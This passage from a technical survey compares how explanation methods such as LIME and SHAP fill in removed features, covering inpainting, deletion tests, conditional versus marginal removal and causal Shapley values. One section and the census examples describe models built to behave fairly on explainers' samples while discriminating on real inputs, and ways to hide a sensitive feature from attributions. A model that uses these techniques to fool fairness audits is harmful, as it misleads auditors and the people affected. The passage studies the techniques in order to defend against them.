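In medicine, a plausible fill can hide a disease or suggest one that isn't there. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) tests an inpainter on mammograms. The classifier's AUROC was 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 when the inpainter replaced tissue in healthy cases, and 0.83 when it replaced the masses in cases with disease. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020) repeats the test with another inpainter. The AUROC was 0.89 on the originals, 0.89 after fills in healthy tissue,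 and 0.86 after fills in diseased regions. On chest X-rays, fills in healthy tissue lowered it only from 0.89 to 0.88.

The small changes in healthy tissue suggest that these inpainters seldom invented signs of disease that the classifier recognized. We can conclude less about redrawing from this test. If the classifier had relied only on the masses and the inpainter had always replaced them with healthy tissue, the AUROC should have fallen towards 0.5. It stayed well above that, either because the classifier also used other tissue or because the fills kept part of the evidence.

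Further warnings come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where networks reconstruct scans from incomplete measurements and, as in inpainting, must supply missing data. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* reports that many of the best-performing models in the second fastMRI challenge, a competition, produced realistic features that were not in the data. A standard measure of image similarity did not detect them, and some abnormal structures looked normal in the reconstructions. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* lists limited or biased training data among the causes of such errors.

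An infiller trained mostly on healthy scans would tend to draw healthy tissue even where the surroundings suggest disease. The removed region's score would then be too high, because the fill removes more evidence of disease than a correct conditional sample would. A doctor might prefer this comparison with healthy tissue, but it measures something different from conditional removal.

### Models built to mislead explainers

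If an explainer's samples are recognizably artificial, someone could deliberately build a model that behaves fairly on those samples and unfairly on real cases. The explanation would then describe the fair behaviour. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this against LIME and SHAP in 2020.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tested whether more realistic samples help explanation methods expose deceptive models. Their three datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,000 loan applicants and 1,994 US communities. On inputs that looked real, the deceptive models used only a sensitive feature, such as race or gender. An explanation passed if it ranked that feature first. To make the test harder, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also prepared deceptive models with the same improved generators that the explainers used.

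A generator based on random forests made LIME much harder to deceive on the first two datasets, but not on the third, the communities data. Many of the 100 features in that dataset are shares of one population, which must add up to 1. The generators probably failed to reproduce this constraint, so the deceptive model could learn to detect samples that violated it. A variational autoencoder made LIME easier to deceive than LIME's ordinary sampling did, perhaps because the autoencoder's settings were poorly chosen.

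SHAP also did best with the forest-based generator, but was less robust than LIME with the same generator. LIME used complete generated rows, while SHAP combined generated values with values from the original input. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that SHAP was less robust because these values may not fit together. They propose generating the missing values from the kept ones, as conditional removal requires, but did not test this for SHAP.

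IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, was already fairly hard to manipulate even with its ordinary samples, and the forest-based generator gave similar results. Realistic samples are therefore not the only protection. The abstract's claim that better sampling prevents manipulation is too strong, given the results on the third dataset.

Other studies also find that realism helps. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) made LIME's explanations more robust by using a generative network for tabular data. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a different defence, which uses anomaly detection to identify deceptive behaviour. It worked better for SHAP than for LIME, which the paper attributes to SHAP's more realistic samples. The 2021 study found the opposite ranking, which makes sense because it gave LIME a generator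 that produced complete rows.

### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to look at the fills. If none of 60 randomly chosen fills shows a fault, the true fault rate is below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. If a fault can change the output by at most 0.8, the resulting error in a leave-one-out score is then at most about 0.04. Fills that the classifier scores very differently from the others deserve particular attention. *OmniPaint* (2025) offers an automatic measure that penalizes object-like structures in a fill and poor agreement with the background. Like the human counts above, it can penalize an object that belongs there.

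Faults are harder to see in a table, but a user can train a classifier to distinguish completed rows from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the sampler is missing some of the relationships between columns. LIME's samples differed clearly from the real records of defendants even in a two-dimensional plot.

A user can also check the infiller by hiding a region in many held-out images, filling it, and comparing the model's average output with its average on the untouched images. The two should match, because correct conditional values average out to the model's average output. If the object in the first example occurred in 2 percent of the images, the output would average 0.116 on the untouched images and 0.58 on the filled ones. The check works only if the choice of region does not depend on what the region contains. If every mask covered an object, the untouched images would all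 contain one, and even a perfect infiller would appear to fail. As in the similar check for surrogates, errors can cancel, so it helps to compare different kinds of scene separately.

Repeating the explanation with a second infiller shows how much it depends on the first. The two should have different weaknesses, as LaMa and a diffusion model do. Attributions can change considerably. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) cites several studies of data with values missing from the start, in which explanations varied with the method used to fill them in. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compared ordinary and improved sampling on four models with no deception involved, and found that LIME's attributions changed considerably while those of SHAP and IME hardly changed. Agreement between two infillers is reassuring but does not prove that either is right, because both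 may have learned the same biases from similar data.

Scores should come with a measure of their spread. *The Explanation Game* (2019) provides confidence intervals for Shapley values and advises users to quantify the uncertainty from approximation. An interval based on repeated fills covers only the random variation between fills, as with the earlier interval from 0.30 to 0.34, so a user should also report the range of scores across infillers.

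Finally, a user can test the whole procedure on a model whose logic is known. If the model ignores a region, that region's leave-one-out score must be zero unless the infiller alters pixels outside the mask. Conditional Shapley values need a different test, since an ignored feature can legitimately receive credit. The user must also know the data distribution to calculate the correct values. Olsen and colleagues began their simulations with a simple, interpretable model as this kind of sanity check, then moved on to more complex ones.

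## Testing explanations when the test also removes features

Most of the comparisons so far relied on deletion tests, which also have to replace the features they remove. If an explainer uses the same fill as the test, its attributions are already based on the kind of output used to score them. Pham and colleagues' ranking of text explanations reversed when they changed the test's fill, and Chang and colleagues tested FIDO partly with the inpainter that had produced its maps.

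This circularity can affect even a very simple model. Let $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, and let the input be $(4, 1)$, so the output is 7. If the test replaces features with zero, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 4 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3, so the best explanation ranks $x_1$ first. If the test uses the features' averages, say 3 and 0, the falls are 1 and 3, and $x_2$ should come first. In general, for a linear model with weights $w_i$ and fill $b_i$, the curve falls fastest when the test removes features in order of

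$$w_i\,(x_i - b_i),$$

which is the leave-one-out score computed with the same fill.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that leave-one-out scores, RISE and integrated gradients are all optimal for linear models when removed features are set to zero. For a test that instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, they conclude that ranking features by weight alone is optimal. This result seems to have the wrong sign, because adding the noise to a feature with weight $w_i$ changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the curve falls fastest when the most negative weights come first. Their broader conclusion that the best order depends on the fill still holds.

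### Removal order and removal method

A deletion test can remove the most important features first, which should make the output fall quickly, or the least important first, which should keep it high. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, show that the effect of this choice depends on how the gaps are filled. In one comparison of three methods, when the most important regions were removed first, integrated gradients ranked first with gaps filled by patches of training images and last with gaps filled by a diffusion model. When the least important regions were removed first, it ranked last with the patches and first with the diffusion model.

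They ran 40 versions of the test on 100 photographs, combining five ways of filling the removed regions, four region counts (from 25 to 5,000) and two ResNet-50 networks trained differently. The tests produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first.

Part of the reason is how quickly each fill destroys the prediction. Let $D$ be the area under the curve when the most important regions go first, $L$ the area when the least important go first, and $R$ the area for a random order. An explanation can improve on the random order by at most $R$ in the first case and $1 - R$ in the second. If a crude fill gives $R = 0.1$, removing the most important regions first leaves little room to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements:

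$$(R - D) + (L - R) = L - D.$$

This score is called the symmetric relevance gain. It produced only seven different rankings across the 40 versions, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces the output backwards through the network, the score's variance across versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided scores.

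Although $R$ cancels, $L$ and $D$ still depend on the fill. Picard and colleagues calculated the same score for 12 explanation methods and 10 fills, using 14,000 explanations, and found that the ranking of the methods still changed with the fill. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw more agreement because their fills removed less information.

Blücher and colleagues also treat a high $R$ as a sign of a reliable fill, because the model can still use the evidence that remains. The diffusion model had the highest $R$. On a vision transformer, its curve was close to the curve for dropping tokens, which suggests its fills disrupt the network very little. But $R$ would also be high if an inpainter redrew the evidence that the test had removed.

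### The explainer-by-test grid

To measure how much an explanation benefits when the test uses the same fill, Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each explanation with all four. The fills were the dataset's mean colour, patches from random training images (marginal removal), a single colour sampled from the picture, and cv2, a classical algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the hole. The table shows how far each explanation's symmetric relevance gain falls below that of the explanation whose fill matches the test, in thousandths. For scale, the cv2 explanation scored about 470 thousandths when tested with cv2, and a random order scores zero.

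| Fill used by the explanation | Test: mean colour | Test: training images | Test: one colour | Test: cv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 65.2 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| Training images | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 47.6 |
| One colour | 10.6 | 60.9 | 0 | 62.1 |
| cv2 | 43.5 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

The explanation that uses the same fill as the test does best on three of the four tests and almost ties on the fourth. The diagonal cells, where the fills match, are therefore weak evidence for any fill. For example, cv2 does better than mean colour by 70.1 on the cv2 test but worse by 43.5 on the mean-colour test.

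A better result for one explanation is more informative when the test uses the other explanation's fill, or a fill that neither uses. Explanations that fill with training images outperform those that fill with mean colour by 22.5 on the cv2 test and 8.1 on the one-colour test, and nearly tie with them on the mean-colour test. Explanations that fill with cv2 do worse than those that fill with mean colour on both tests whose fill neither uses, by 7.2 and 29.2. The second of these is the one-colour test, which is not quite neutral because a single colour resembles a mean colour.

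This grid gives no evidence in favour of conditional fills, but cv2 is a poor substitute for a generative inpainter because it can't draw an object. Blücher and colleagues used diffusion only in the test, because it took too much compute to use in the explanations. When the most important regions were removed first in the diffusion test, Shapley values improved on the random order by 0.22 with training images and 0.20 with mean colour, and LRP improved on it by 0.21. LRP's small lead over mean-colour Shapley values slightly contradicts their claim that Shapley values with a mismatched fill still beat the best alternatives. The claim holds on the cv2 test, where mean-colour Shapley values scored 0.40 and LRP 0.35.

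*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports that its modified version of RISE improved the deletion score for ResNet-50, where lower is better, by 14 percent on the ordinary test and by 25 percent on the paper's own variant. The 14 percent figure is more convincing because the ordinary test was not designed alongside the method.

### What the shape of a hole gives away

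ROAR, which retrains the classifier on the altered inputs, removes the problem of unfamiliar fills but creates another. The new classifier may learn the answer from the position of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image. With $I$ for mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another,

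$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect explanation marks the object. Once the test removes the object, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is zero. But the hole is on the side where the object was, so the mask carries one bit about the class. If the fill is grey, the mask is visible in $x'$ and the last term is zero. The retrained classifier then gets every answer right, so the perfect explanation looks useless. If the fill were undetectable, the last term would be one bit and the total would be zero, as it should be.

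Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10 with eight gradient-based explanation methods. A network trained only on the black-and-white masks reached almost 80 percent accuracy in the best case, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. Another network could identify almost without error which pixels the test had replaced with the mean colour.

Their remedy is a fill that is harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Since some neighbours may also be missing, the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so a network can't recognize the exact averages. The table shows the rank correlation between the results of different tests. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the explanation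 methods identically.

| Tests compared | Mean colour | Noisy average |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference. Their test, ROAD, took 33 seconds to evaluate one explanation method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

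These correlations show that the tests agree more, but two tests can agree on a wrong ranking. The leak can't fully explain the improvement, because the correlation also rose from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining, when the classifier can't learn a code from the masks. That rise probably happened because the images looked less strange. In a large hole, averaging neighbours produces a smooth, blur-like patch, so the fill can still be recognizable and keep some of the original colour.

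### Evaluation models trained on random masks

EVAL-X, the evaluation model of Jethani and colleagues, avoids this leak because it is trained on random masks instead of the explanation's masks. It also doesn't require replacing removed features with realistic values.

The tests also included chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was right in 75.0 percent of cases using only the selected regions, close to the 78.0 percent of a model that used the whole image. EVAL-X was right in only 54.0 percent of cases using the same regions, barely better than guessing.

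REAL-X uses the same kind of predictor as EVAL-X, so its high EVAL-X scores are another case where the explainer matches the test. The simulated data provide better evidence, because the features that determined the label were known. REAL-X selected 93.5 to 98.4 percent of those features, and the other methods selected 75.6 to 86.3 percent.

EVAL-X would still accept proxy features even if one trained it on the model's outputs instead of the true labels. In the earlier example of a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, an explanation that showed only $x_2$ would let the evaluation model predict the output correctly 90 percent of the time.

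### Benchmarks that vary the fill

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods using 11 fills, including noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and images that kept part of the original's frequency spectrum. The methods' ranking on the deletion test varied greatly with the fill, both for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer. Their ranking on the insertion test was more stable for ResNet-50, but about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from its training data. The stable ranking may therefore mostly show which methods most quickly bring the network's representation of an image close to those of its training data.

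They also found that the fills that removed the most information produced the least familiar images. They propose making a fill for each model by optimizing an image until the input to the network's last layer is close to zero. This fill offered a better trade-off than the others. However, an explainer could use the same image, which would bring back the original circularity.

Picard and colleagues reject generative fills because of cases like the following. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies only by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly marks the snow. When the test removes part of the snow, an inpainter paints more snow, so the output stays high and the correct explanation fails the test. An explanation that marked the dog would do no worse, because the inpainter would replace the dog with snow too. Picard and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Since the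 new snow is a correct conditional fill, the example shows that a deletion test with a conditional fill measures lost information. Such a test can therefore miss a feature that the model uses if that feature can be inferred from the context.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found the same dependence in medical imaging. Its results depended on whether it filled regions with the image's mean, the midpoint between the image's lightest and darkest values, or the average of healthy training images. The paper found no clear criterion for choosing among these fills, so it rejected the test for its setting.

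Other recent papers keep the test but add checks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) runs it with two fills, the mean colour and the noisy average of Rong and colleagues. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, compares the explanation's ranking of the inputs with a random ranking and a ranking by input size. The ranking by size is a useful check because a fill near zero changes large inputs the most, so an explanation could do well just by ranking them first.

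*From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone can considerably change the outcome of such tests by choosing settings that look harmless. It proposes ranking explainers across many settings, which makes it harder to pick a favourable test. But if most of the settings fill in removed features in similar ways, the combined ranking will still favour explainers that fill them in that way too.

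### What a known answer can settle

Simulations allow a more direct test because the experimenter knows the data distribution and can calculate the true conditional values. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the value given only $x_2 = 1$ is 0.9, so an infiller that leads to 0.7 is wrong. But the simulation cannot show whether the conditional attributions of 0.3 and 0.2 explain the model better than the marginal attributions of 0.5 and 0, because each pair is correct for its own definition of removal.

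The mean squared error used to compare tabular samplers has the same limitation, because the conditional value minimizes it by construction. A deletion test can't distinguish the two pairs of attributions, because it uses only the order of the features and both pairs put $x_1$ first.

If the experimenter writes the model by hand, the test can show whether an explanation identifies the features the model uses. Knowing only the rule that produced the labels gives weaker evidence, because a trained model may have learned a different rule. The definition of importance also matters, as it did when Crabbé and van der Schaar changed the State test for time series.

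Synthetic images let researchers remove part of an object without leaving a hole for an infiller to fill. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) builds its birds from separate parts, so researchers can render the same bird without its beak and measure how the model's output changes. This shows how the model responds when the beak is absent. It is not the conditional value, because a conditional infiller should draw the beak back in if nearly all birds have beaks.

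*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses a dataset with a planted confounding feature that covers many pixels and varies little in position. A network trained on such images will probably rely on the planted feature, but the experimenter should confirm this by changing that feature while leaving the genuine one alone.

### Boxes and human highlights

Another common test compares an explanation with human annotations, such as a box around an object or the words that justify a label, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes. The test uses no infiller, so it avoids the circularity, but people mark what they would use themselves, which may differ from what the classifier uses. If the classifier recognizes huskies by snow, a correct explanation highlights areas outside the box around the dog and fails the test. A method that always outlined the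 most prominent object would pass without running the classifier.

User ratings have the same weakness. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, people rated maps from a modified sliding-patch method much higher than maps from the original method on satisfaction, trust and understanding. But users who can't see what the classifier relies on can't judge whether the maps are correct.

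An explanation's agreement with human judgment is better evidence of its accuracy when a separate experiment has shown what the model uses. If replacing the background hardly changes a classifier's output and replacing the object changes it greatly, a map that highlights the background is probably wrong.

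## Fidelity to the data against fidelity to the model

The choice between conditional and marginal removal depends on what the explanation is for. Frye and colleagues defend conditional removal, arguing that a model's behaviour on real inputs matters most. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal because they think an explanation should show what the function does with its inputs. Both are good arguments with awkward consequences.

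### Models that agree on every real input

Suppose a model receives the same temperature twice, as $C$ in Celsius and $F$ in Fahrenheit, and outputs $0.01\,C$. On every real input $F - 1.8\,C - 32 = 0$, so adding any multiple of this expression leaves the predictions unchanged:

$$f_k(C, F) = 0.01\,C + k\,(F - 1.8\,C - 32).$$

Frye and colleagues point out that whenever features are linked like this, a family of functions behaves identically on the data. Conditional removal runs the model only on inputs that fit the data, so it gives every function in the family the same explanation. On a day 10 °C warmer than average, each reading gets 0.05, whatever the value of $k$. Marginal removal combines the Celsius reading of one day with the Fahrenheit reading of another, and the attributions become $0.1 - 18k$ and $18k$. With $k = 1$, they are −17.9 and 18, although the output is only 0.1 above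 average.

An engineer might still want to see those numbers, because no conditional explanation can reveal that the two models respond differently to a sensor error. If the Fahrenheit sensor read one degree too high, the output of the model with $k = 1$ would be too high by 1, while the original model's output would not change.

A developer can use the same freedom to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature. If the other columns determine a person's sex, the developer can replace sex in the model's formula with an expression computed from those columns. The new model makes the same predictions on real people but doesn't use the sex column, so marginal removal assigns that column zero attribution.

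Frye and colleagues demonstrated this on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network on 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, and it reached 85 percent accuracy. They then continued training with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\,\big|f(x_{\text{sex}=1}) - f(x_{\text{sex}=0})\big|, \qquad \alpha = 3.$$

The penalty is large when changing only the sex column changes the output. The resulting model was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of people. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the two models' conditional explanations remained similar.

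Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal removal can hide bias, but the high agreement between the two models doesn't prove that the second was still using sex through proxies. If sex had only a small effect on the original predictions, a model that stopped using it would also agree with the original for almost everyone. Sex would also keep its conditional credit, because it is correlated with other features that predict income. A more direct check would compare the gap between men's and women's average predictions before and after the extra training.

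In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a harsher test on the same kind of census data and found that conditional credit can also be manipulated. They built a network that favoured one sex, then trained it further to reverse the effect of sex on unrealistic inputs. Over 99 percent of its predictions on test data stayed the same, but the attribution for sex became negative under marginal removal and fell by more than half under both conditional estimates.

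This is weaker evidence against conditional removal than it seems. One of the two estimates came from a surrogate, and for that test Yeh and colleagues altered the surrogate instead of the model. The other used an estimated data density that gave some weight to every completed input, even implausible ones, so the altered behaviour could still affect the result.

They also give a theoretical argument that applies even to exact conditional values. Suppose two models give different predictions for only one person in a thousand, and nobody else shares that person's values on the features in $S$. The average in $v(S)$ then covers that person alone, so the whole difference between the models enters the explanation. Two models are certain to get the same conditional explanation only if they agree on all real inputs, so agreement on 98.5 or 99 percent of predictions isn't enough to guarantee it.

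### Conditional values of an ideal model

The second argument of Frye and colleagues concerns a model that has learned the data perfectly, so that its output for a label $y$ is the true probability $p(y \mid x)$. Under conditional removal, the value of a coalition is

$$v(S) = \int p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; dx'_{\bar S}.$$

The product inside the integral is the joint probability of $y$ and $x'_{\bar S}$ given $x_S$. Integrating over $x'_{\bar S}$ leaves

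$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

the probability of the label given only the kept features. The Shapley values then measure how much each feature helps to predict the label, as the retrained forests on the drug survey confirmed.

This is useful to someone who wants to learn about the data, but the explanation contains nothing specific to the model. Any other ideal model would get the same attributions, and one could estimate them from labelled data without a model. If the model is imperfect, the attributions mix the features' information about the label with the model's mistakes.

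In the outlier test of Frye and colleagues, described earlier, the data do determine the right answer. In one example, marginal removal ranked the seventh feature above three of the five deviant ones. Its attributions accurately described how the detector responded to splices, but they did not show what made the point unusual.

Frye and colleagues also found that marginal removal can make a useful feature look harmful. They averaged each feature's attribution to the probability of the correct label over the dataset, which should show how much the feature contributes to accuracy. On abalone measurements, one feature had a large negative average under marginal removal, while all the averages were positive under conditional removal.

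They explain the effect with disease severity, treatment intensity and death. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, half receive intensive treatment, and the two go together in 90 percent of cases. A model correctly predicts the following risks of death:

| | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Severe illness | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The average contribution of treatment to the probability of the correct label is −0.023 under marginal removal and 0.054 under conditional removal. From the negative figure, a reader would wrongly conclude that the model would be more accurate without treatment as an input.

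However, marginal removal gives better attributions for a single patient. A severely ill patient on intensive treatment has a predicted risk of 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5. Marginal removal gives 0.35 to the illness and −0.05 to the treatment, which is consistent with the model predicting lower risk when treatment is more intensive. Conditional removal gives 0.19 to the illness and 0.11 to the treatment, because intensive treatment is a sign of severe illness. A doctor who read 0.11 as the treatment's effect on risk might stop the treatment.

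### Removal as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the world from the number that a program receives as input. Changing the number in a patient's age field, for example, does not make the patient older. Asking what an input contributes to an output means asking what would happen to the output if we set that input to a certain value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as $do(X_S = x_S)$, which differs from observing that $X_S = x_S$.

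Observing a high blood pressure makes it more likely that the patient is old. Typing a high blood pressure into the program doesn't change the age field. An intervention on the inputs in $S$ therefore leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

which is marginal removal. The removed features keep their correlations with one another and lose only those with the kept features.

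The argument doesn't require knowing how the real features affect one another, because a program's inputs always cause its output. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal removal, which SHAP's software used, was the right choice, and that efforts to bring the software closer to the conditional value were a mistake.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They compared both kinds of Shapley value on randomly generated linear models with three or ten features, some with coefficients of zero, and on linear models trained on smartphone motion data. Marginal removal was much closer to the correct attributions, which they defined as

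$$\alpha_j\,\big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big)$$

for a feature with coefficient $\alpha_j$. But this is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The only errors marginal removal could make were sampling errors, and the experiments in effect measured how far conditional attributions differ from marginal ones.

The argument convincingly shows that marginal removal isolates the effect of setting an input, but it does not show that this effect is of interest when the resulting inputs never occur. For the pair of temperatures above, setting one reading and leaving the other unchanged is a strange experiment unless a sensor can fail.

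### Loan applicants and cancer genes

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal using one example for each side. In the first, an applicant who was denied a bank loan wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of default.

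The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. Conditional removal had given some credit to features that were only correlated with those in the model, so changing them had no effect on the prediction.

However, the test was bound to favour marginal removal. The log odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so setting feature $i$ to its average lowers them by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the feature's marginal Shapley value. No other ranking could lower the log odds faster than ranking features by this value. The test also assumes that applicants can set one feature to its average while everything else stays the same. But an applicant who pays off a debt from savings changes two features at once, and nobody can change their age.

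In the second example, the goal is to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, using either conditional or marginal removal. At every position, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, and both did better than a random order.

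Conditional removal did better here because the lasso, when several genes are correlated, tends to keep one and drop the others, which may include the gene that matters. Marginal removal gives a dropped gene no credit, while conditional removal gives it part of the credit of the gene that took its place. Chen and colleagues found that marginal removal also shared the credit when the model was an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes during training. A researcher looking for candidate genes can therefore change the model instead of the removal method.

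### Restricting the model to realistic splices

Several methods try to combine the advantages of both kinds of removal. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, which intervenes on the inputs but ignores results that fall outside a region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}(X \in Z) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]}{P\big(X \in Z \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big)}.$$

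In the simplest version, the explainer fills in the removed features by marginal removal, discards every resulting row that falls outside the region $Z$, and averages the model's outputs on the rest. $Z$ can be the set where the data density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest set that contains, say, 99.9 percent of the data. A classifier trained to separate real rows from altered ones can also define $Z$.

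Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. Unrestricted interventional removal always ranked the first feature higher. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature higher for 4 percent of points, and exact conditional removal did so for more than 30 percent.

They then made the model depend strongly on the second feature, but only outside a region containing 99.9 percent of the data. The unrestricted version now ranked that feature first for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10 percent. By definition, ManifoldShap's values should not have changed, so the rise probably comes from errors in estimating the region or the averages.

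Taufiq and colleagues also used data on criminal defendants and on US communities. The classifier used only race on realistic inputs and two artificial columns, both correlated with race, elsewhere. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an artificial column first, while the other methods ranked an artificial column first more often than race. But the classifier's behaviour changed exactly at the edge of the region that Taufiq and colleagues had estimated. A real attacker would not align the change with that edge, and ManifoldShap does not protect against changes inside the region.

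ManifoldShap's attributions depend on the choice of $Z$. A large region brings back implausible splices, while a small one brings back credit for unused features, because discarding unrealistic splices creates a new link between the kept and the removed values. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored feature gets zero if $Z$ is a box, where each feature's allowed range doesn't depend on the other features. Correlated data don't fill a box, so the guarantee fails in the cases the method was designed for.

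### Weighting the output by the data density

Yeh and colleagues don't set a boundary. They multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $b$ is a baseline, as in baseline replacement. Unrealistic inputs have a density close to zero, so the model's behaviour there hardly matters. They require that if two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ satisfy $|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \epsilon$ everywhere, no coalition's value may differ by more than a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. They prove that their formula is the only one that meets this requirement together with several others, such as linearity and symmetry. In their census test, the attribution for sex fell only slightly after the manipulation.

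The method is also quick to train. For an image classifier with 50 classes, training the network that estimates the density took 74 seconds, while training a surrogate took 2,976 seconds.

The price is that the attributions no longer explain the model's output. They add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(b)p(b)$, which few users would want to know. Taufiq and colleagues give an extreme example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly:

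$$f(x)\,p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

All the credit goes to the feature the model ignores rather than the only one it uses. Even a model that always outputs 1 can have non-zero attributions, because the density changes from one input to another.

The deletion test of Yeh and colleagues shows the same trade-off on images. Their method had the best (lowest) area under the curve when the test used the model's output multiplied by density, at 0.207, compared with 0.270 for baseline replacement and 0.348 for a surrogate. Baseline replacement was best when the test used the model's output alone, at 0.504, compared with 0.549 and 0.556 for the other two methods.

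### Adding causal knowledge

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, start from the same intervention as Janzing and colleagues but apply it to the world instead of the program. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \int f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p\big(x'_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big)\, dx'_{\bar S}.$$

If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter makes low temperatures more likely, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. Adding a feature to a coalition then has a direct effect, through the model's response to the feature itself, and an indirect effect, through the change it causes in the features still missing. Marginal removal includes only direct effects.

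Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that uses $x_2$ and ignores a correlated feature $x_1$. As in the earlier linear example, conditional removal gives $x_1$ some credit, whatever causes the correlation. Causal removal gives it the same credit if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or if each influences the other. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, or if a hidden factor causes both, $x_1$ gets no credit, because changing it would not change $x_2$.

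They applied the method to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December. Both days were about 13 °C. Marginal removal explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal removal also attributed part of the predictions to the season, reflecting that 13 °C is cool for October but mild for December.

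Asymmetric Shapley values, which always add causes before their effects, put most of the emphasis on the season. They can also change when a causal link is added that has no effect. Suppose a model has two independent binary features and outputs 1 when they differ. For an output of 1, each feature gets 0.25. Declaring that the first feature comes before the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 0.5 but leaves the ordinary causal values the same.

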